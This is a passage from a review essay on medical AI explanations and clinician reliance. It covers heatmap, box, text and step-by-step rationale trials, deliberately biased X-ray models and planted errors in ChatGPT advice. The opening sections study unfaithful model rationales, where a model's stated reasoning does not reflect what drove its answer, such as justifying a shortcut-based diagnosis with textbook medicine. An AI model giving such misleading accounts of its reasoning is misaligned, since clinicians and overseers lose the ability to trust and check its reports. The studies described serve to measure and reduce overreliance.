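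Afolabi and colleagues also asked the models to quote the words in the question that supported each step of their reasoning, then blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six mostly small or older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Google's MedGemma-27B, using 150 exam questions. They removed each clinical concept that a model had cited, and 23.3% of the removals changed the answer.

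Both papers treat these low figures as signs of unfaithfulness, but removing one clue at a time can miss evidence the model used. Suppose a question contains five clues to pneumonia and the model needs any three of them. Removing any one clue wouldn't change the answer, so all five would seem irrelevant even though the model used them all. This could also explain what Bolla and colleagues call a paradox: removing a concept changed the answer less often when the answer was right (21%) than when it was wrong (40%). They suspect shortcuts, but the right answers may also have had more evidence behind them, so that losing one piece mattered less. The hint tests are more convincing because the researchers know what changed the answer and can check whether the explanation mentions it.

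To test whether a medical model that reads both images and text relies on its written reasoning, researchers can alter that reasoning and see whether the answer changes. But a changed answer doesn't prove that the model relies on its own reasoning. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) points out that the model may defer to whatever text it receives.

The strongest evidence that written rationales show what a model used comes from hard problems. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps, it has to use what it writes, so the text is part of the calculation. Barez and colleagues accept this and want faithfulness tested task by task. A rationale is more likely to be faithful for a long diagnostic puzzle than for detecting a consolidation on an X-ray, which ordinary image networks do without writing anything.

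A rationale can also be useful without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. If a model recognises a disease from similar cases in its training data but justifies the diagnosis with textbook medicine, a doctor can still check the textbook argument against her patient. This check may show her that the diagnosis is poorly supported, but it won't reveal a shortcut, because a model that relies on a surgeon's ink marks near a mole can still write convincingly about the mole's irregular border.

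## Whether explanations reveal a biased or faulty model

Even when a heatmap faithfully shows that a model used a shortcut, a clinician still has to recognise the shortcut. In a 2023 trial in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians would. They built models with known biases, showed hospital clinicians the predictions with or without heatmaps, and counted how many diagnoses the clinicians got right.

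### The trial of deliberately biased models

The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who care for hospital patients in 13 American states. They reviewed nine vignettes online of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, participants judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease that narrows the airways. A patient could have more than one of these conditions.

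According to The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, the first two vignettes had no AI predictions and measured baseline accuracy. The next six included AI predictions, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six AI vignettes used a standard model, which the team had trained to be reasonably accurate, and the other three used a biased one. The team randomly assigned participants to see heatmaps (226 people) or only scores (231).

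The trial's registry entry, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three biases:

- a high score for heart failure in any patient with a body mass index of 30 or more
- a high score for pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or over
- a high score for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray.

Each participant met only one of these biases. The scores for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model.

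No hospital used these research models, but their biases were realistic. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, had found that networks could recognise a patient's age, sex and body mass index from a single X-ray, with an AUC of at least 0.90 for each. They then trained a network on data in which heart failure was unusually common among patients over 63. Its AUC for heart failure was only 0.66 on patients for whom that link did not hold. Reusing features that a network had learned from pneumonia cases without the skew raised the AUC to 0.84.

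Grad-CAM generated the heatmaps in the trial, and participants saw one only when the model's score was above 50. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that was trained to predict age but presented to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. On one X-ray, its heatmap highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and spine, where low bone density is a sign of age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it. Co-author Michael Sjoding told Axios in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) that the heatmap of the model biased on weight highlighted body fat.

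Without AI, clinicians got 73.0% of the diagnoses right.

| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy mainly by lowering specificity, meaning that they diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. This fits the design, because all three biases pushed scores up. The average loss of 11.3 points may understate the effect, because the registered outcome counts all three diagnoses for each patient and the model was biased on only one. If the whole loss fell on that diagnosis, clinicians' accuracy on it dropped by about 34 points.

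A hospital could easily overlook such a bias. Suppose 15% of its patients are over 80 and get the biased predictions with heatmaps, and everyone else gets the standard ones. Average accuracy would rise by about 2.4 points (0.85 × 4.4 − 0.15 × 9.1), even though the oldest patients would be diagnosed less accurately than without AI.

### What the confidence interval excludes

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who did not. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the data are compatible with heatmaps improving accuracy, reducing it slightly, or having no effect.

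The confidence interval excludes a benefit large enough to fully offset the harm from the biased model. Even if the true benefit were 7.2 points, clinicians using the biased model with heatmaps would still be about 4 points less accurate than they were alone. Heatmaps are also unlikely to have done much harm, since the lower limit is a further loss of 2.7 points. But the trial can't rule out a benefit of 7.2 points, which would undo nearly two-thirds of the harm from the biased model. The published conclusion that heatmaps did not mitigate this harm is therefore a little too strong.

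The interval's width implies a standard error of about 2.5 points. A trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error, so this one could reliably detect only a benefit of about 7 points or more. Halving the interval's width would take roughly four times as many clinicians, or about 1,800.

The results for the standard model make a large benefit harder to believe. Heatmaps seem to have helped slightly with both models, adding 1.5 points with the standard one, which had no bias to expose. If clinicians had been using the heatmaps to spot bias, the gain should have been much bigger with the biased model, where there was an 11-point loss to recover.

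### Why the heatmaps may have failed

The participants were not radiologists and may not have known how to read a heatmap. Jabbour said afterwards that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. But she also told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the heatmaps to be obvious, with the model "completely focused" on areas unrelated to the disease. It takes little training to see that a heatmap highlights a collarbone instead of a lung. It takes more knowledge to conclude that the prediction is therefore worthless, and that conclusion isn't always right. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM often missed devices that the model had detected correctly, so a clinician could reasonably distrust the heatmap but accept the prediction.

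Scrambling explanations without telling anyone is one way to learn whether clinicians read them at all, as *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes for insulin doses.

Three biased cases also gave participants little chance to see a pattern. If half of the patients over 80 in such a survey really had pneumonia, a perfect model would give all three high scores one time in eight. Older people are at greater risk of pneumonia, so a high score for an 85-year-old looks sensible. The model's bias exaggerated a true association, and many biases in practice will probably do the same.

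Nobody told the participants which predictions came from a biased model. A warning that the model might be reacting to age would have given them a reason to look at the bones. Omitting the warning made the trial more realistic, because a hospital that knew about the bias would presumably fix the model instead of warning its staff.

The survey setting could have affected the result in either direction. A careless answer would not harm a real patient, so participants may have checked less than they would at work. On a ward they could have ordered another test or watched how the patient responded to treatment, but they would have had other patients waiting. The participants were also fairly young, with a median age of 34.

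The trial's display showed no heatmap for scores of 50 or below, a gap that better training wouldn't close. Jenna Wiens, who led the study with Sjoding, gives the example of a model that learns from data in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. Such a model would give some women with heart failure a low score, leaving clinicians with no explanation to question.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

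If three cases are too few to expose a faulty model, more cases might be enough, especially if clinicians find out what happened to each patient. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians recruited through the research website Prolific. The physicians read that an AI had classified patients with an invented disease as highly or "lowly" sensitive to an experimental drug, though there was no real AI system. They saw 60 patients, 30 with each label, decided whether to treat each one, and learned immediately whether that patient had recovered.

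The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug was useless, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the treated and untreated recovery rates as the correct rating.

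| | Drug works: high label | Drug works: low label | Drug useless: high label | Drug useless: low label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Right answer | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians' mistake in the first experiment is more understandable than it looks. They gave the drug to more of the high-label patients, so about 65% of those patients recovered, compared with 48% of the others. Anyone who counted only recoveries would have thought the AI was right. Asthmatics with pneumonia looked low-risk for a similar reason. To avoid the mistake, a physician had to compare the two labels separately among treated and untreated patients. But each physician left an average of only about three high-label patients untreated, which was too few for a good comparison. Each left about 13 low-label patients untreated,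 and the average rating for that group was almost exactly right.

That excuse doesn't work for the second experiment. Recovery was equally common in every group, and physicians left an average of about 19 of the 30 patients with the low label untreated, so they could have seen that these patients did as well as the others. They still gave the drug an average rating of 47 for patients with the low label and 68 for patients the AI had favoured.

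Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, because the disease was unfamiliar, doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and nobody had told these physicians whether the AI had been tested. These reasons are a fair defence of the physicians' treatment decisions but a weaker one of their ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

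The results may have little to do with AI in particular. Internet volunteers made the same mistakes in the team's earlier experiments, whose instructions did not emphasise AI, and neither of the new experiments included a group that treated patients without labels. In the first new experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug. The experiments also contained no explanations. Even so, they undermine the hope that clinicians will learn from ordinary experience which model to distrust. On a real ward, outcomes arrive later and are harder to interpret than in the experiments.

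### Deliberate errors in advice from ChatGPT

A language model's advice comes in sentences, which doctors can read more easily than a heatmap. In two randomised trials in Pakistan, researchers deliberately put errors in such advice. Researchers have also used deliberately wrong scores in mammography experiments.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the earlier trial, which ran from June to August 2025 and used GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since replaced. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. NEJM Clinician's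 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

Three physicians who did not know which participants had seen the errors graded the answers, including the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the errors.

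The advice contained errors in only half of the second group's cases. If physicians in both groups did equally well on the other half, the adjusted loss on the cases with wrong advice was about 28 points. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show how much of this loss was harm caused by the wrong advice. Some of it may have come from not having correct advice, which would have helped.

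Training in critical evaluation evidently didn't protect these doctors. A follow-up tested a **nudge**, a change to how a choice is presented that leaves people free to decide. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to see recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 with or without the nudge. The study again used six cases, three of them with deliberate, clinically significant errors.

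The nudge had two parts. One was a notice of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The other was a rating of the particular recommendation, with a coloured light. Lahore University of Management Sciences, which registered the trial under the same title, described in advance how the light would work. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average would set the colour:

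- red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests
- orange if it was above that accuracy but below 100%
- green only if it was 100%.

Suppose ChatGPT's test accuracy is 85%. Ratings of 60%, 80% and 85% average 75%, so the light is red. Ratings of 90%, 95% and 100% average 95%, so it is orange. Oddly, if ChatGPT's test accuracy were 97%, the second recommendation's light would also be red, even though nothing about the recommendation had changed.

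Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the size of the loss in the GPT-4o trial, but the comparison is rough because the trials used different models and physicians.

The gain could disappear where errors are rarer. Suppose the nudge raised physicians' scores by 20 points on cases with wrong advice, but lowered them by 5 points on cases with correct advice by making physicians doubt that advice too. The average score would rise by 7.5 points if the advice was wrong in half the cases, as in this trial, but fall by 2.5 points if it was wrong in a tenth of them.

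### Is a prompt to check better than a reason?

The nudge had a clearer effect than the heatmaps, but that is weak evidence that prompts work better than explanations. The two confidence intervals overlap between 1.4 and 7.2 points, and the trials measured different outcomes: one scored written reasoning about planted errors, and the other counted correct diagnoses made with a biased X-ray model. Neither trial compared a prompt with an explanation on the same cases.

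The nudge also worked as a second opinion, because its coloured light showed physicians which recommendations three language models had rated as doubtful. A reminder to check every case doesn't help a physician decide where to spend her time. The trial can't separate the light's effect from that of the accuracy notice.

The light may also be less useful in practice. People had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, and GPT-5.1 was one of the three models that judged them. A model is much less likely to flag its own mistakes than ones it would never have made, and the other two models may well make some of the same mistakes because they learned from similar text.

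*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), a study by much of the Michigan team, tested a nearly perfect warning of model errors. The researchers gave 259 clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure with predictions from an academic model that used X-rays, laboratory results, vital signs and demographics. One group saw every prediction. For the second group, the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold all the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and replaced each with a message that the model "defers to you". No real system could identify its errors so well. The table shows treatment decisions for the conditions whose predictions were withheld from the second group.

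| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment but missed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions ended the unnecessary treatment they had caused, but clinicians still missed more patients who needed treatment than they did without AI. Everyone in that group had confirmed that the message was not a judgment about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have read it as a sign that the disease was absent, or paid more attention to the diagnoses the AI did score. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had. The clinicians who had used them were a small group and more of them were doctors, so experience with the tools may not explain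 the difference.

Wrong predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 points in this study, and removing them recovered only 5. The remaining drop, from 62% to 55%, was not statistically significant, and this study measured treatment, while the earlier one measured diagnosis. Still, the result makes the heatmaps' failure less surprising, because it may be unrealistic to expect any display to fully restore clinicians' unaided accuracy once an AI is involved.

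A good warning also requires knowing when the model is wrong. The researchers had the correct diagnoses, and the language models in the nudge trial were judging errors people had planted. The biased X-ray models would be harder to catch, because other networks trained on the same skewed data would probably agree with them.

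## Whether explanations help readers of X-rays and scans reject wrong advice

In the Michigan trial, clinicians had to use heatmaps to detect a bias that affected a whole group of patients. A model can also mistake one shadow for another on a single film. A radiologist should be more likely to catch that kind of error, because she can compare the explanation with the image.

In 2021 Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave radiologists and doctors from internal and emergency medicine chest X-rays with suggested diagnoses, some of which were wrong. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but the researchers labelled some as AI advice. Radiologists rated the advice labelled as AI lower in quality, but wrong advice made the doctors less accurate whichever label it had.

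Gaube's team then tested explanations in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023). The explanations were markings on the X-ray, and the AI was again simulated. 106 radiologists and 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine each reviewed eight cases, six of which counted toward the results. The markings raised the non-radiologists' accuracy to about the radiologists' level. They made no significant difference to the accuracy of the radiologists, who got most cases right without them.

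This second experiment can't show whether markings help doctors reject wrong advice, because all the advice in it was correct. The benefit may also be smaller for AI advice than the title suggests. In the preprint's regression, markings multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.3 when the advice was labeled as human and by only about 1.3 when it was labeled as AI, though this difference could be due to chance.

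### Boxes against typical examples

In 2024 Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reused the cases from Gaube's first experiment and included wrong advice. Their 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors from internal or emergency medicine, mostly still in training. Each read eight chest X-rays with help from "ChestAId", which was presented as an AI tool that performed about as well as experts. The tool did not exist, and radiologists had prepared its advice and explanations. The advice was right on six of each doctor's eight cases.

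Half of the experiment used local explanations, which were boxes drawn around the important parts of the patient's X-ray. The other half used global explanations, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's, with a note that the AI had found them similar. Doctors looked at the patient's X-ray first, then saw the advice and could accept, change or reject it.

| Doctors' accuracy | Boxes | Typical examples |
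|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes were clearly better when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the small difference in favour of typical examples was not statistically significant. With p again as the AI's accuracy, these figures give boxes the higher overall accuracy when

7.5p > 2.5(1 − p),

which means whenever the AI is right more than 25% of the time. Any tool that a hospital would consider buying passes that test.

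The 25% estimate is imprecise because the experiment included only 429 answers to wrong advice. A rough 95% interval for the effect of boxes on those answers runs from 11 points worse to 6 points better, ignoring that each doctor gave several answers. If the effect were 11 points worse, doctors would still do better overall with boxes once the AI was right about 59% of the time.

However, boxes lead to more correct diagnoses overall than typical examples without helping doctors catch more of the AI's errors. With an AI that is right on 900 of 1,000 films, doctors would diagnose about 859 correctly with boxes and 794 with examples. About 76 of the AI's 100 mistakes would lead to a wrong diagnosis with boxes, compared with 74 with examples. Nearly all the benefit of boxes comes from doctors making better use of correct advice.

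The individual cases suggest why. When the advice was correct, boxes raised accuracy from 46% to 64% for a rib fracture and from 80% to 97% for a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. They made no difference for one of the collapsed lungs, which 97% of doctors diagnosed correctly with either display. A box drawn by an expert shows a doctor where to look for a fracture she might have missed, which is closer to a colleague pointing at the film than to an explanation of a model's reasoning. A real model's heatmap may highlight the wrong place, as Saporta and colleagues found.

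The experiment also had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so it can't show that boxes are better than plain advice, or that either display helped doctors reject errors. Doctors were right only about 25% of the time when the advice was wrong, but they might have done just as badly with plain advice.

### What the confidence scores and "simple trust" measured

ChestAId also showed a confidence score between 65% and 94%. When its advice was correct, the benefit of boxes over examples depended on this score and the doctor's speciality. Non-radiologists did better with boxes only when confidence was 80% or more, and their odds of a correct diagnosis were then about five times higher than with examples. Radiologists clearly did better with boxes only when confidence was below 80%, and their odds were then about three times higher. Prinster and colleagues suggest that non-radiologists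 found boxes especially persuasive when confidence was high, while radiologists were especially sceptical of typical examples when confidence was low.

This result is weak evidence of how a real confidence score would work, because the researchers chose each score at random. Advice with 94% confidence was no more likely to be right than advice with 66%, so ignoring the number would not have made a doctor less accurate. High-confidence advice also came with tighter boxes and more classic examples, so the doctors may have been responding to the pictures instead of the percentage.

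To explain why boxes helped, the team proposed a measure called **simple trust**, which is how quickly a doctor's final diagnosis aligns with or diverges from the AI's advice. They describe it as "reliance without verification". Simple trust was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they warn that boxes could increase overreliance.

The warning is reasonable, but the measure can't distinguish careless agreement from quick checking. Suppose two doctors check the advice equally carefully and both agree with it completely. One needs 20 seconds to inspect a box, and the other needs 25 seconds to compare two X-rays. The first doctor's shift toward the advice works out to 5 percentage points per second and the second's to 4, so the first scores higher on simple trust. Doctors did spend less time on advice with boxes, averaging about 19 seconds compared with 23 for advice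 with typical examples. The accuracy figures are a better guide to overreliance, but they don't establish whether boxes increased it.

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how useful the doctors found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. So a hospital that chose between these displays by asking its staff would probably miss the difference in accuracy.

### Heatmaps from a working model

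In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Julian Senoner and colleagues asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. One group saw a score from an AI model, and the other saw the same score with a heatmap. The team had built the model for the study, so both its mistakes and its heatmaps were real.

The radiologists' balanced accuracy was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% without. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of films with lesions they caught and the share of healthy films they cleared. Both groups caught 90.4% of the films with lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The radiologists cleared about 77% of healthy films with heatmaps and 68% without.

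Senoner and colleagues had expected heatmaps to help people both follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. Only the first happened among the radiologists.

| | Score alone | Score with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong advice | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The fall in the second row is weak evidence of harm. The model's published accuracy implies that it missed two of the seven films with lesions and raised three false alarms, so each radiologist had only five errors to catch. Radiologists in the heatmap group caught an average of about 0.3 fewer errors each, and the paper doesn't test the difference statistically. On these point estimates, heatmaps improve average accuracy when the AI is right more than about 42% of the time. As with the boxes, the average improves because people accept more correct advice.

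The model was right on 90% of the films, while the radiologists were right on about 79% with heatmaps and 71% without. But the model identified only five of the seven films with lesions, while the radiologists identified more than six on average. Missing a possible cancer is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, so hospitals might well prefer the radiologists' mistakes to the model's.

In another experiment in the same paper, heatmaps helped workers at a Siemens factory catch errors. The workers, who were inspecting circuit boards, overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions with heatmaps and 86.4% without. They also had a picture of a faultless board beside each one they inspected. When a heatmap highlighted a component, they could compare it with the picture to see whether it was missing or damaged. Radiologists have no comparable picture of a patient's lungs unless there is an earlier X-ray.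 This may explain why heatmaps helped the factory workers catch errors but not the radiologists, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

### Heatmaps, text or both

Kayser and colleagues compared heatmaps with written explanations and included more wrong advice. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists. Each saw 20 X-rays with advice alone, 20 with advice and a heatmap, 20 with advice and text, and 20 with all three. A research model trained on real radiology reports wrote the text, and Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps. Participants believed they were using four different AI systems, but the same model diagnosed every X-ray.

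Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. When the advice was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than those with heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Overall, participants accepted 67.3% of the advice that came with text, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays.

The worst cases were the "misleading" ones, in which the diagnosis was wrong but the text was mostly accurate. In these cases, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

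Combining text with a heatmap looked most promising. When right advice came with a good explanation and wrong advice with a poor one, participants who saw both displays were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw plain advice. When the quality of the explanation didn't match that of the advice, the combination lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, though that result was just short of statistical significance. A hospital can't show only the matching explanations, because it doesn't know in advance which advice is right. The benefit therefore depends on building models whose explanations get worse when their diagnoses do.

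On average, participants ranked text explanations first, even though these had misled them, and heatmaps last, below no explanation at all. They also judged the AI with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text. Their low opinion of heatmaps may have protected them from wrong advice, since people who distrust a system have more reason to check it.

A smaller survey suggests the opposite about heatmaps. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, showed 33 doctors and medical students eight kinds of explanation for X-ray diagnoses, some of them mock-ups. About half of the participants trusted the false diagnoses, and heatmaps led to the most false answers. But each kind of explanation was shown with only one right and one wrong diagnosis, so heatmaps may have done badly because the case with the wrong diagnosis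 happened to be hard. Participants liked a box with a written report best, but 32% of the diagnoses they made with it were false and another 20% were partly false.

### Step-by-step rationales from GPT-4

The most favourable result for written reasons comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The AI was a 2024 version of GPT-4, since replaced. One group worked without AI, and the other three each saw a different kind of output:

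- a plain answer, sometimes with a brief explanation
- a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, with a short justification for each
- a step-by-step rationale leading to one diagnosis.

Radiologists given the step-by-step rationale scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those given the plain answer. The 7.2-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the true benefit could be very small. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and computer skills.

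Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. They also report how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, which is a direct test of that claim.

| Share who followed the advice | Plain answer | Ranked list | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
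| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the step-by-step rationale as with the plain answer, so the rationale did not make them better at rejecting errors. They followed wrong diagnoses much more often with the ranked list. In three of the seven cases where the list's first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second, yet radiologists usually chose the first.

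The second row also suggests that radiologists did not check the explanations carefully. If they had tested each step, a faulty explanation should have made them less willing to accept the diagnosis. With the step-by-step rationale, they accepted 94.0% of right diagnoses that had a faulty explanation, slightly more than when the explanation was sound. They were right to accept these diagnoses, but they seem to have found the rationale persuasive without noticing its faults.

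Part of the gain came from GPT-4 giving correct advice more often. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 when it gave a plain answer. One more correct case can add up to 5 percentage points to a radiologist's score, or about 2.5 if she would have solved half of such cases despite wrong advice.

To remove this advantage, the researchers looked only at cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists scored 94.0% with the rationale and 89.6% with the plain answer, and the difference was not significant. The percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases. Scores this high also suggest that GPT-4 was right on most or all of the cases, so the result is weak evidence about whether the rationale helps radiologists catch GPT-4's errors.

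A separate regression on all cases adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, and the rationale still had an advantage over the plain answer (P = 0.016). The format may therefore have a benefit beyond GPT-4's extra correct answer. The table suggests that any benefit came from radiologists accepting more of the right diagnoses.

### Brain scans

In one study, adding a heatmap to an AI prediction barely improved neurosurgeons' accuracy. The study, summarised in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), had 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The heatmaps were made with SmoothGrad, which averages maps from several slightly altered copies of the image. The review does not name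 the AI model.

The rise from 87.7% to 88.5% when the heatmap was added was not statistically significant. The heatmap condition came last, so even this small rise might reflect practice. Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless cite the full rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of a positive effect on decisions, although the prediction alone accounts for 5.2 of the 6 points.

The same problem affects a recent report on bleeding in the brain. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) described a randomised trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 24 October. The trial's data are from 2023. Its design and 125 participants match those of a preprint by Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, so the two almost certainly describe the same experiment.

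Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced readers each reviewed 50 head CT scans three times in separate sessions, once without AI, once with only an AI prediction, and once with a prediction and markings on the scan. The AI's advice was right on 80% of the scans. Neither Yesil's report nor the preprint's abstract names the AI system.

Correct advice with markings multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. With this advice, a reader who would have been right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time. The figure does not cover wrong advice or compare advice with and without markings.

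In the preprint's abstract, Gaube and colleagues report that the markings reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that did show bleeding. They report no similar reduction in overreliance there, and they call for remedies beyond current explanation methods.

The team's main conclusion is that rejecting right advice (underreliance) did more damage than accepting wrong advice. This is partly because the AI was usually right. With 50 scans and an 80% accurate AI, a reader gets 40 pieces of right advice and 10 of wrong advice. If she rejects 15% of the right advice and accepts 40% of the wrong advice, she makes six mistakes by rejecting right advice and four by accepting wrong advice. Underreliance then causes more of her mistakes, even though she is much more likely to make a mistake when the advice is wrong.

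*Calibrating Reliance* reports a similar imbalance in simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six settings, including knee MRI and spinal X-rays. AI advice raised average accuracy by 2 points, and participants lost more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. If a hospital's readers often dismiss an accurate tool, a display that makes them more willing to follow it may be worth having, but the hospital would still need another way to catch the tool's errors.

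### How rarely imaging studies test for wrong advice

Explanations look safer in the published record than in these experiments. Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations for medical images. Of the 33 that explicitly measured trust or confidence, 24 reported an improvement, as did 23 of the 34 that measured decisions. Only six explicitly tested safety, for example by including deliberate errors or by analysing right and wrong predictions separately. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

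In one of the harmful cases, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. In the other, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. In the study with mixed results, explanations that used typical examples made clinicians more confident in both right and wrong predictions.

Most of the studies were also small, with ten or fewer evaluators in 33 of the 51. The study the review describes as most rigorous had 118 evaluators, but they were not experts. Only one study tested explanations during live care. It used Grad-CAM heatmaps in an emergency department, and the doctors did not change their diagnoses.

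The two studies that found a safety benefit both used displays designed to prevent blind agreement with the AI. One made the AI's answer harder to accept without thought. The other showed contrasting explanations in support of opposing answers. A box or heatmap usually supports only the answer the AI has given.

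## How expertise changes the effect of explanations in skin diagnosis

Patients, family doctors and dermatologists all try to judge the same kinds of spots and rashes, so researchers can show AI advice about skin to people with very different amounts of training. A dermatologist may be able to check an explanation that a patient has to trust.

### Four displays and a faulty model

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) tested how the form of AI advice affects people who diagnose pigmented spots. The 302 participants came from 41 countries, and more than half were board-certified dermatologists. The AI was a ResNet34, an image network that the team trained to choose among seven diagnoses. It was right on 80.3% of a public set of test images. Participants diagnosed each image alone, then saw one of four kinds of support and answered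 again:

- the AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- the AI's probability that the spot was malignant
- similar images with known diagnoses, which the AI had retrieved
- the share of earlier human readers who had chosen each diagnosis.

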